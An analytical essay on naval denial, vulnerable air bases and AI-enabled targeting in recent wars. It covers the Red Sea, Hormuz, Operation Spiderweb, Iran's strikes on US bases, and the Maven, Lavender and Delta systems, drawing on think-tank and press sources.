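The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. US and British warships shot down mixed salvos of drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. When RUSI reviewed the fighting in 2024, the Houthis had not hit any coalition warships.

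They did much better against merchant ships, which carry no such defences. In June 2024 a Houthi drone boat struck the bulk carrier *Tutor*, in what Hochberg calls the first successful modern attack of this kind on a commercial vessel. The largest shipping firms diverted their vessels, and much of the trade went round Africa even though the navies won nearly all their engagements. Brookings' *The new disorder at sea and the limits of American sea power* describes the cost of rerouting as worldwide.

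Successful defence was expensive, because Aster interceptors cost much more than many of the missiles they stop, according to RUSI. RUSI also notes that a ship can't safely reload its vertical launch tubes at sea in even moderate waves. A hypothetical ship that carries 90 interceptors and fires two at each incoming weapon could engage 45 weapons before it had to leave to reload. If the nearest friendly port were also under threat, the ship would have to go further and stay away longer. RUSI concludes that keeping a fleet supplied may be harder than protecting it.

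### Hormuz in 2026

Iran has taken denial further, even after US forces wrecked much of its conventional navy. It mined the Strait of Hormuz soon after the war began, and Brookings judged that US forces had been unable to reopen it fully. By then, US forces had used the equivalent of three years of Tomahawk missile production at current rates in the attempt.

Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz has varied with the attacks. *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a near standstill on 14 August after attacks on two more ships. A British monitoring centre recorded 31 attacks in and around the strait in October, compared with 53 from March to September (ABC News, *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level*, 2026). Most of the ships were following the Omani coast, on a route that US forces help to keep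 open.

At the start of December, about eight ships a day were crossing the Strait of Hormuz with their tracking transponders on, 6% of the pre-war level of about 138, according to shipping data in EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). Actual traffic was higher, because smaller tankers have been crossing with their transponders off and transferring their oil to larger ones outside the strait. ABC News' experts think Iran stepped up its attacks to break this system.

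Iran doesn't control the strait either. The US blockade turns back ships bound for Iranian ports, so each side denies passage to the other's trade. The blockade also shows that large ships are still useful. By Hochberg's own account, US forces had turned back 45 vessels by 1 May, some as far away as the Bay of Bengal, and guided-missile destroyers did much of the enforcement.

### Were the boats at Hormuz autonomous?

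On 12 July 2026 three US Corsair boats blew up at the Bandar Abbas naval base, in an attack on a submarine and ship maintenance facility. CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) calls this the first American use of sea drones in combat. (The claim needs the word "modern". In 1944 the US Navy prepared 54 radio-controlled boats full of explosives for the landings in southern France, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* recalls.)

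The public record doesn't show whether people or software steered the Corsair drone boats that the U.S. used to attack Iran. The maker, Saronic, calls the Corsair an "autonomous surface vessel", according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military uses Corsair maritime drones to attack Iran* (2026). In the trade magazine WorkBoat, the president of another drone boat company attributed the word "autonomous" to Central Command's description of the strike, but the command's statement uses only "sea drones" and "unmanned surface vessels". The command's video, described in Breaking Defense's *In first, US uses sea drones in combat in Iran strikes* (2026), includes a view from one boat's bow as it closes on a dock. A person could have steered by that picture, but software could also have guided the boat by satellite navigation alone, because the dock was a fixed target.

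Iran seems to be using uncrewed boats as well. On 29 November US forces destroyed what Central Command described as a Revolutionary Guard drone boat trying to lay mines, according to Newsweek's *Iran's Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026). *Australia's Littoral Imperative*, an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, calls Iran's boats autonomous but then explains that an operator controls several of them remotely. Hochberg also equates autonomous with uncrewed, describing Ukraine's fleet as "almost entirely autonomous (unmanned)". Much of the evidence for autonomy at sea shows only that the boats had no crew on board.

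### Are large warships now liabilities?

Hochberg argues that denying an enemy use of the sea once required a chokepoint or an ocean-going navy, and that long-range drone boats have removed the need for either. The Snake Island Institute's editor writes that the cost ratios make traditional naval procurement "look like organized waste". The institute is more careful in its main text, warning that other states can't easily reproduce the Black Sea's confined geography.

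RUSI, RSIS and ASPI's Strategist all disagree with Hochberg, for different reasons. The Strategist notes that mines, torpedoes, submarines and aircraft each led people to predict the end of the surface fleet. RSIS stresses that Ukraine's strikes depended on targeting data from US satellites and NATO surveillance. RUSI also points to Russian incompetence. For months Russia failed to hit Ukraine's last surface warship, even while the ship was shelling targets near Kherson, and RUSI suspects that Russia's armed services couldn't combine their sensor data quickly enough.

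RUSI's boldest argument rests on a comparison of loss rates. Russia lost 22 vessels in the first two and a half years of the war, or 0.03 for every 100 days that a ship spent in the theatre. The US Navy won off Okinawa in 1945 despite losing ships to Japanese suicide aircraft at nearly seven times that rate, about 0.2 per 100 ship-days.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Dividing 22 losses by RUSI's rate gives about 73,000 ship-days, or about 80 ships present on every day of the war. That number must include many ships in harbour, whereas the American ships off Okinawa were there to support a landing. A fleet that stays in port will have a low loss rate even though it is no longer doing its job. The 22 losses also amount to more than a quarter of an 80-ship fleet. RUSI accepts that even a low loss rate can cripple a navy over a long war, because ships take so long to replace.

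Bad Russian practice can't be the whole explanation, because the US Navy hasn't restored normal traffic at Hormuz. The Red Sea suggests that a competent crew with good interceptors can keep a warship afloat in narrow water, but can't necessarily persuade a tanker to follow it. Bad practice therefore seems to explain more of the warship losses than geography does, but less of the lost trade.

Part of The Strategist's case also quickly became outdated. On 10 July 2026 it described a truce of sorts in the Black Sea that let Russia and Ukraine trade unhindered. Four days later, Burke (2026) reported in *Ukraine targets another 11 Russian ships in Sea of Azov* that Russia was looking for other shipping routes. The Strategist is still right that Ukraine lacks general control of the sea. But Ukraine did reopen a corridor for its grain ships by pushing the Russian fleet away, so denying an enemy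 the waters near home can restore a little control.

### What the open ocean would show

None of these attacks tested a well-defended warship under way far from land, where a ship is much harder to find and catch. A destroyer that can make 30 knots could be anywhere within 180 nautical miles of where a satellite saw it six hours ago, an area of about 100,000 square nautical miles. A ship in the Strait of Hormuz, which is about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, has far less room to move. DefenseScoop gives the Corsair's speed as over 35 knots. A boat chasing the destroyer at 35 knots would gain five nautical miles an hour and need 20 hours to close a gap of 100 nautical miles.

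The strongest evidence would be repeated hits on escorted ships in mid-ocean by an attacker without a great power's satellites. If cheap weapons could do that, Hochberg would be right and carriers and destroyers would have lost most of their value. If escorts kept defeating those weapons and merchant ships kept sailing, the warships would have lost value only near coasts and in straits. Software that can search for a ship and recognise it without a radio link would matter far more in a mid-ocean fight than it has in attacks on harbours.

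### How much of the loss is due to AI?

Public evidence suggests that Russia would have lost nearly all the same warships even if Ukraine had not used AI. Russia had pulled its main ships out of Sevastopol by early 2024, a year before AI targeting spread widely on Ukraine's small drones. Hochberg writes that Ukraine has since given its drone boats autonomous targeting for when jamming cuts the link to their operators, but does not name any ship that a boat found or hit this way.

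The Sea of Azov is a better candidate. Ukraine's Defence Ministry claimed a record 236 ships struck in July 2026 and credited much of this to winged middle-strike drones, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Continues Attacks on Russia’s Black Sea Patrol Boats*. Axe reported that drones of this class had been using AI targeting against supply trucks since the spring. A merchant ship at 10 knots moves about 300 metres a minute, so a drone can't simply fly to a set of coordinates, but the ship is large, slow and easy to pick out against water. If the drones over the Azov carry the same software, some of the hits probably depended on it. The lesson, according to a comment in RUSI's *Ukraine turns Sea of Azov into graveyard for Russian ships* (2026), is that "you do not need a navy to interdict a sea lane".

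Software may also help the defenders. RUSI expects machine vision to be useful quite soon for distinguishing drone boats from waves, a job that now takes up scarce helicopters.

Requiring a person to approve every attack would have saved few, if any, of the warships Russia has lost, and it would not reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

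## Are air bases still safe places to keep aircraft?

Even the small charge on an FPV drone can destroy a parked aircraft, because the aircraft can't dodge, its skin is thin, and its tanks often hold tonnes of fuel. Air forces accepted this weakness because few enemies could reach a distant base. Distance also gave radar crews time to spot an attack, and air defences faced only the few weapons that could fly that far.

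A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes more than five hours to cover 1,000 kilometres. A ballistic missile covers the same distance in about ten minutes. A small drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour from a truck 5 kilometres away arrives in three minutes, and the base's long-range radars may never see it. (The speeds are illustrative.)

Established military powers gained the most from safe bases. Russia could keep its bombers thousands of kilometres from any enemy, and the United States could keep aircraft close to its adversaries, behind radars and interceptors that few other states could afford. Ukraine attacked the Russian bases in 2025 by smuggling in small drones, and Iran attacked the American ones in 2026 with missiles and larger drones.

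### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used 117 FPV drones to attack bomber bases deep inside Russia. According to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, local drivers unknowingly brought the drones by truck to within 5 to 10 kilometres of the bases. The roofs of the wooden containers holding the drones opened by remote control, the drones flew out, and the trucks then self-destructed. The drones had a range of little more than ten kilometres, so they could not have reached the bases from Ukrainian territory. NIDS thinks Russia had regarded the bases as safe from attack.

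Ukraine's security service, the SBU, targeted five air bases, where some of the aircraft were as far as 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the attack on one base, Ukrainka, failed because munitions exploded on the way there.

Ukraine at first said it had hit 41 aircraft. According to CBS News' *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian bombers seen in satellite photos*, the SBU's chief put the damage at more than $7 billion. Independent counts of destroyed aircraft are much lower:

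| Source of the count | Hit or damaged | Of which destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU claim | 41 | – |
| NATO official | 40 | 10 to 13 |
| US officials | about 20 | 10 to 11 |
| Satellite images and drone footage | up to 23 | 15 |

The NATO estimate comes from Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025), the American estimate from bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025), and the image-based count from The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*. The estimates agree fairly well on how many aircraft were destroyed but not on how many were damaged, probably because a few shrapnel holes are harder to see from space than a burnt-out bomber. Ukrinform's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty counted 11 bombers, one of which may only have been damaged.

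The SBU said that 41 aircraft made up a third of the force, which implies a force of about 120. The 10 to 13 aircraft destroyed were therefore about a tenth of it. Ukraine used 9 to 12 drones for each aircraft destroyed, including the drones that never reached Ukrainka. One of the two main types, the Tu-22M3, costs about $100 million, according to United24 Media's *Satellite images confirm 13 Russian strategic bombers destroyed*. Russia no longer builds the Tu-22M3 or the other main type, the Tu-95, so it can't replace its losses with new aircraft of the same type.

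It isn't publicly clear how many bombers Russia can still fly in late 2026. These counts date from June 2025, and Russia may since have repaired some damaged aircraft or stripped them for parts. Its continuing missile strikes on Ukraine don't show how many bombers still work, because Russia also launches missiles from ships and from the ground.

### What the software did in Spiderweb

The drones ran ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) explains that the software kept the drones on their paths when pilots temporarily lost the signal. Such an autopilot steadies the aircraft and uses satellite navigation to fly it between stored map points. It doesn't have to recognise anything, and it isn't AI in the sense that matters here.

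The SBU said it had used more than an autopilot. Its statement, quoted in TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault*, described a combination of "autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms and manual operator intervention", and said that some drones switched to AI when they lost their signal. The warhead then went off automatically on contact with the designated target, which a simple contact fuse can also do. Chatham House also cites reports that the Ukrainians trained software on old Russian aircraft in museums so that the drones would strike the planes' weak spots.

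In *We have the technology*, an article in a Swedish military journal, Winberg argues that early commentators were wrong to credit AI. The SBU released footage showing planned, satellite-guided routes, with pilots steering the drones onto their targets. An article in Lawfare, a US national security publication, likewise found no evidence for claims that the drones were fully autonomous. Both accounts fit what the Institute for the Study of War wrote the same month, that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator to identify the target.

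The autopilot's role is therefore well supported, and AI terminal guidance is plausible for some of the drones. But the SBU is a party to the war, and public evidence doesn't link any particular destroyed bomber to AI. The bombers were large and stationary, and pilots could see them on video, so Ukraine would probably have destroyed most of them without AI.

### Iran's strikes on US bases

Iran could reach the Gulf bases with missiles and long-range drones without smuggling anything, and it used these weapons from the first day of the war. Reo, Magdy and Toropin (2026), in *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings*, checked damage against satellite images for the Associated Press and spoke to four regional officials. They found that by the end of August more than 115 strikes claimed by Iran or allied militias had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites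 with US equipment.

Radars were among Iran's earliest targets. Within two days Iran had destroyed the enclosures around US radar systems in Kuwait and Bahrain, and it hit portable radars in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. The US Army owned only 13 radars of the type hit in Jordan, which cost about half a billion dollars each. More than 50 successful strikes on 18 locations followed in the first month, mostly in areas with aircraft. A base without its radar gets less warning, which gives its remaining interceptors less time to engage.

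At least 30 strikes hit Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, damaging or destroying at least 15 hangars. *US Air Operations Center in Qatar Was Severely Damaged by Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Iran directly hit the air operations centre in Qatar that had run American air campaigns in the region.

In a September report, the Pentagon's inspector general gave the first official account, confirming damage to hundreds of buildings at US bases in eight countries. Much of this damage must have occurred before April, given how many strikes Reo and colleagues found in March. Press reports often date all of it to April, May and June, the quarter named on the report's cover, but *Iranian strikes damaged hundreds of US military buildings, dozens of aircraft* (Peck, 2026) quotes a Central Command statement that refers to damage "during the conflict".

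These figures count only damage, so they don't show what share of Iran's weapons got through. Scanlon (2026), in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*, reports that Central Command said launches had fallen by more than 90% by late March. Yet on 27 March Iran still hit an E-3 Sentry, a large radar aircraft that directs other aircraft in battle. The strikes made the bases riskier to use, but the United States kept bombing Iran throughout this period.

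### What happened to the 81 aircraft

The most quoted figure for American losses is 81 aircraft, from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). It covers aircraft lost or damaged from any cause up to early October. Sorting the entries by cause shows how few of them concern air bases:

| Cause | Number | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian strikes on the ground | 15 | 8 F-15E fighters, 5 KC-135 tankers, 1 E-3, 1 A-10 attack aircraft |
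| Lost or damaged on missions, mostly to enemy fire | 8 | 3 MQ-1 drones, 1 F-15E, 1 F-35A, 1 A-10, 2 helicopters |
| Friendly fire | 3 | 3 F-15E |
| Destroyed by US forces during a rescue | 6 | 4 AH-6 helicopters, 2 MC-130J transports |
| Accidents | 3 | 2 KC-135, 1 helicopter |
| No cause given | 46 | 45 MQ-9 Reaper drones, 1 MQ-4C drone |

*US lost or damaged 81 aircraft in Iran war, report says* (Abraham) attributes the friendly fire to Kuwaiti air defences, which shot down three American fighters in the confusion of an Iranian attack. The rescue was for the crew of an F-15E that went down over Iran.

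Of the 15 aircraft Iran hit on the ground, eight were lightly damaged and returned to service. The congressional list doesn't describe any of the other seven as destroyed, although the E-3 took a direct hit and may never fly again. Some of the Reapers could also have been on the ground, which would raise the total. On these numbers, Ukraine's FPV drones destroyed more large aircraft in a day than Iran is known to have destroyed on the ground in seven months.

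Still, crewed aircraft were damaged or destroyed on the ground more often than anywhere else. Excluding the 49 drones, Iran hit 15 of the remaining 32 aircraft on the ground. The tankers and the E-3 also matter out of proportion to their number, because fighters depend on them for fuel and information. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Scanlon that Iran had systematically targeted these support aircraft.

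### Is there any AI in Iran's strikes?

Public totals, such as Reo and colleagues' count of "drone or missile strikes", don't separate missiles from drones, so only individual attacks can be sorted by weapon. Ballistic missiles damaged the eight F-15Es in Jordan, according to Abraham, and a missile damaged the five tankers, according to the headline of a Military Times story that Scanlon cites. The E-3 was hit in a combined missile and drone attack. A drone struck the naval base in Bahrain on the first day. Missiles therefore seem to have done most of the known damage to parked aircraft, while drones helped wreck buildings and radars.

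This evidence doesn't show whether Iran used AI in its weapons or to choose targets, because satellite images show only the damage. But Iran had little need for AI, since hangars and fixed radars stay in place for years and a missile or drone can reach their coordinates by inertial or satellite navigation. Grieco attributes the pattern to "deliberate doctrine, or something close enough to it", which people could have drawn up long before the war.

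Parked aircraft are harder to target because they move. A tanker may be on a different part of the airfield by the afternoon. Software that searches recent satellite images could help an attacker track it. A person with the same images could do this too, but more slowly and only for a few airfields.

### Where AI would make the difference

AI changes the smuggled-drone attack more than the missile barrage. A base with no warning can still jam the link between a drone and its pilot, but AI terminal guidance weakens that defence. Software that recognises aircraft would help the attacker further by letting it send drones to an airfield without knowing exactly where each bomber stood. It would also reduce the number of pilots needed at once, which would be 117 if all 117 drones were launched together with one pilot each.

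However, an attacker with better software and drones would still have to hire a driver, get a truck past checkpoints and bring the drones within a few kilometres of the runway. Lawfare stresses the months of planning and the luck behind Spiderweb, and Chatham House attributes much of its success to surprise, which will be harder to achieve again.

For the Gulf bases, AI is a secondary concern. A large ballistic missile aimed at a known hangar is dangerous with or without AI, and the main limits on defence are radar coverage and the supply of interceptors. A rule requiring human approval for every attack would do almost nothing to protect these bases. The rule might preserve some of the value of jamming around a remote bomber base, but only if it also covered AI terminal guidance.

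### Shelters, dispersal, decoys and distance

Public data on how many flights each protective measure costs are scarce, so a simple model has to do. Suppose a fighter spends six hours on the ground between missions and one hour over its target area, and cruises at 800 kilometres an hour. If the base is d kilometres from the target area, the most sorties it can fly in a day is:

24 / (6 + 1 + 2d/800)

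At 300 kilometres this gives 3.1 sorties a day. (Tired crews and broken parts would reduce the number in practice.)

Hardened shelters reduce the sortie rate only slightly. If moving the aircraft in and out adds half an hour, the rate falls to 2.9. A closed concrete shelter should stop a small drone, though not necessarily an accurate ballistic missile. Chris Biggers, an analyst quoted by United24 Media, found that three of the Tu-22M3s destroyed in Spiderweb were in hardened shelters. The wreckage was visible to satellites, which suggests that these "shelters" had walls but no roof. Roofed shelters for tankers, bombers and radar aircraft are expensive because the aircraft are so big. Aircraft shelters also don't protect the base's fuel, radars or command centre.

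Dispersal limits what one raid can destroy. If 48 aircraft are split evenly among four bases, an attack on one base can destroy at most 12. But each base then needs its own mechanics, fuel, munitions and air defences. If thinner support raises the time on the ground from six hours to eight, each aircraft's sortie rate falls by a fifth, to about 2.5 a day. Dispersal also works better against a missile barrage than against smuggled drones, because it forces an attacker to spread its missiles over more targets but gives the defender more perimeters to guard. Russia's bombers were already at several bases thousands of kilometres apart when Ukraine sent trucks carrying drones to five of them.

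Decoys take ground crews' time but hardly affect flight operations. An attacker that can't tell 12 real aircraft from 12 fakes wastes half its weapons. The fakes have to be moved now and then, or anyone comparing satellite images will notice which aircraft never fly. CBS News reported that images taken after Spiderweb showed unusual objects on top of some undamaged Russian aircraft. Their purpose isn't certain, but objects that break up an aircraft's outline could hinder recognition software more than they would a human pilot.

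Moving out of range offers the most protection but restricts operations the most. At 1,500 kilometres, the rate drops to 2.2 sorties a day per aircraft, so an air force would need almost 40% more aircraft to fly as many missions. Fighters would also depend more heavily on tankers, which Iran has shown it can hit. The distance needed to be out of range also depends on the weapon. Jordan borders neither Iran nor the Gulf, but Iranian missiles still reached the F-15Es there in September.

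### What the United States moved

The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) states that Central Command dispersed its forces across the region, often to new locations, to make them less vulnerable and keep them fighting. Two regional officials told Reo and colleagues that the United States had moved many of its assets out of the Persian Gulf, and one said these included aircraft, air defences and communications systems. Central Command declined to comment, but a Pentagon spokesman said American bases were "well protected".

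The attacks on Bahrain, a naval logistics hub, also forced Central Command to rely on more distant supply hubs such as Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean. The resulting supply cycle took 14 to 18 days, according to the Associated Press' *US watchdog tallies Iran war's hit to weapons stockpiles, military bases* (2026).

US forces also left their last bases in Syria by mid-April and withdrew from a diplomatic support centre in Baghdad. Iran's attacks don't fully explain this. The Lead Inspector General's *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026), which covers the separate mission against the Islamic State group, attributes the faster withdrawal to both the Iran war and the Syrian government's capture of the country's northeast in January.

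It is undecided whether the Gulf bases will regain their old role. Gulf News has reported that Washington is weighing troop cuts and underground facilities in the region. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, said the Iranians "blew the hell out of Bahrain" and that a task force was studying whether the Navy needed to repair the base there at all.

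## Does AI-enabled targeting help the strong more than the weak?

While Iran was hitting American bases, the United States was using AI to help choose targets in Iran. So far, AI-enabled targeting has most helped states that already had the aircraft and bombs to strike a longer list of targets. Ukraine is a partial exception, because allies and foreign companies supply much of what it lacks.

### Where the software saves time

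Armies follow roughly the same steps to attack a target with or without AI. Suppose a missile launcher is hidden in an industrial estate. A drone or satellite collects an image of the site. An analyst detects something worth a second look, then identifies it as a launcher rather than a crane. Staff officers rank it against other targets, a commander approves the attack, a crew carries out the strike, and someone assesses the damage to decide whether to strike again.

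Militaries collect far more images than people can look at. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how Maven, the main US targeting software, deals with this. Its computer vision draws yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone images, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label. Maven also shows data from many sources on one map (179 sources at US Central Command in 2024). It then suggests which aircraft or missile could make the strike, lets the user send the order, and shows the result. Staff used to do this by moving data by hand between eight or nine systems.

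Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software made the gathering ten times faster and left the analysis alone, each job would take this fraction of the original time:

0.97/10 + 0.03 ≈ 0.127

The staff would work about eight times as fast. Even if gathering took no time, they would work only about 33 times as fast (1/0.03), because someone would still have to do the analysis. Going faster than that would require spending less time analyzing each target.

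In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The corps needed about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The staff saving may be smaller in combat, since data links presumably work better in an exercise than under attack, but even a much smaller saving would be large.

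### Who can use a longer target list?

A longer list is of little use to a force that can't strike what is on it. Leaving aside the quality of the targets:

strikes per day = the smaller of (targets approved per day, targets the force can hit per day)

Suppose two states each approve 100 targets a day, and software raises this to 1,000. A state that can hit 1,000 targets a day goes from 100 strikes to 1,000. A state that can hit 20 still makes 20 strikes, although it can now choose better ones. (The numbers are illustrative.)

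The weaker side may also have fewer targets to search for. Iran mostly attacked fixed bases and tankers in a narrow strait, while the United States was trying to destroy a whole arsenal, including mobile launchers.

Early in the Gaza war, Israel's air force seems to have run short of approved targets before bombs. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Chief of staff Herzi Halevi said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets.

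### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The shortage didn't last. According to Ben Daniel, the army said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than double its total for all 51 days of the 2014 war. That is about 430 a day, up from fewer than 150 in 2014. Ben Daniel, a fierce critic of the war, credits AI with ending the shortage. Looser rules about whom and what to attack would also have lengthened the list, and Netanyahu was asking for them, telling Halevi in the same account, "I don't care about targets."

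The army used two main systems. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggested buildings and other objects for analysts to examine. Lavender scored how likely each person was to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, according to Washington Post sources cited by The Jerusalem Post. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of address or phone number.

The best-known figures come from *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that error rate held across the list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.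 At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The officers also said that the army usually bombed these men at home at night, with their families there, so one mistake could kill many people.

Israel's army, the IDF (2024), calls reports that the systems select targets "completely false". Its statement, last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database, not a list of people to attack. Army rules require an analyst to examine each suggestion independently and an intelligence officer to approve the target. A commander then weighs the expected harm to civilians and decides whether to strike.

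The two accounts are more compatible than the denial suggests, because the army describes its rules while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war, and 20 seconds of checking is still human review. A treaty that required a person to approve every attack, without saying how carefully, might therefore change nothing here. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth, because the army had not let them examine the systems when IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, reviewed the evidence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also reports no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

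Few states could copy these systems even if they had the code. RUSI describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts, who draw on drone footage, intercepted calls and records of people's movements. Israel had collected this data on a small territory next door, where its aircraft could fly almost freely.

### Maven in the Iran war

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. That comparison probably overstates the software's effect, since the attackers chose the date and could prepare much of the first day's target list in advance.

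*The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Boot) says US and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 for US forces alone, but over 38 days. The White House figure averages about 340 a day, a third of the opening rate. This fits a CSIS estimate, quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

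Klare writes that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, then suggested which unit should strike, with what weapon and by what route. Since late 2024 it had also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Commanders could ask for lists of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system could use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

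It isn't public how many of the 13,000 strikes depended on any of this. The Pentagon and Palantir, the company that builds Maven, declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in the war. The White House total included 1,450 industrial targets, and analysts could have listed most factories by hand years before. Software probably mattered more for mobile launchers, which may move before a slower staff can prepare a strike. It also let a small staff keep up with a pace that would once have required thousands of people.

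In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former US Navy intelligence officer, argues that the United States can use AI in war only because of decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people. The Pentagon is still adding to that investment. Its Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

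### Delta, built from cheap parts

Ukraine began with much less. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* traces Ukraine's Delta system to 2016, when volunteers made a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. Troops now open Delta on phones and tablets. It gathers information from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and scouts, and a program called Avengers searches the video for Russian equipment. Delta runs on servers abroad, where Russian missiles can't reach them, and frontline units connect through Starlink, an American satellite internet service.

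Ukraine's Delta combat system carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and troops used it to log 200,218 strikes on enemy targets in June 2026, or over 6,600 a day, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. In August 2025 the ministry put the figure at about 2,000 a day.

On these numbers, Ukraine hits as many targets in two days as the United States hit in more than a month of bombing Iran, but the comparison means little. Ukraine's count includes individual soldiers and small drones, while a single target in Iran might be a missile factory. The rise in Ukraine's count since 2025 also doesn't isolate the effect of the software, because Ukraine had many more drones by then and units earn points for the strikes they record.

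Avengers takes an average of 2.2 seconds to detect equipment, with 70% accuracy, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). Janes quotes the ministry as saying that the system detects 70% of all targets, which is a different claim. If 70% of its alerts are right, three in ten are false alarms, set off by things like tractors or burnt-out wrecks. If it finds 70% of the targets, it misses three in ten but may seldom raise a false alarm. In both cases a person still has to check the screen, but the software spares them thousands of hours of watching empty fields.

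Ukraine's use of the Delta map shows that a state without a large air force can find targets on a huge scale. Ukraine could hit those targets only because it also had millions of cheap drones.

### Can weaker states rent the same ability?

Some people in the industry expect AI-enabled targeting to widen the gap between strong and weak militaries. Al-Monitor quotes a speaker at a Palantir event who called this "a have, have-not world" and argued that a system able to cut the whole targeting process from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. The argument for this view is that a state needs data, computing power, sensors and munitions, and established military powers are the most likely to have all four.

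The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* gives a reason to doubt that AI-enabled targeting helps the strong more than the weak. Most smaller states can't build an advanced model, because that takes skilled people, good data and export-controlled chips. But leading AI companies have dropped their bans on military use, so these states can license a model instead of building one. Ukraine also used Palantir software to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. Palantir therefore helped a country with almost no satellites of its own, as well as the United States, which has the most.

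How widely AI-enabled targeting spreads depends on which parts of it a state can buy or rent. Models, cloud servers and satellite images are available commercially, but training analysts takes years and building a fleet of bombers takes decades. Ukraine built drones to make up for its lack of bombers, but it still relies on foreign suppliers for much of the rest of what it needs.

An AI supplier can also refuse some military uses. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "any lawful use", but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the military had depended on a single AI vendor. But it could turn to OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which all agreed to supply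 its classified networks. A small state might have no alternative supplier, and a heavily sanctioned one, like Iran, may struggle to find any supplier at all. Models that anyone can download reduce this problem, but they don't provide the satellites that help find targets.

Rented AI therefore seems more likely to strengthen the friends of powerful states than their enemies.

### Is judgment worth more when prediction is cheap?

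Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb have a theory of when military AI works. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020), they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a net is a launcher. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the launcher justifies the risk to the flats next door. They argue that as machines make prediction easier, good data and human judgment become more valuable, just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. They restate the argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) and warn that good data and human judgment may be too scarce in war.

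They expect automation to work best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in logistics. Where the goal is clear but the data are poor, they expect targeting errors.

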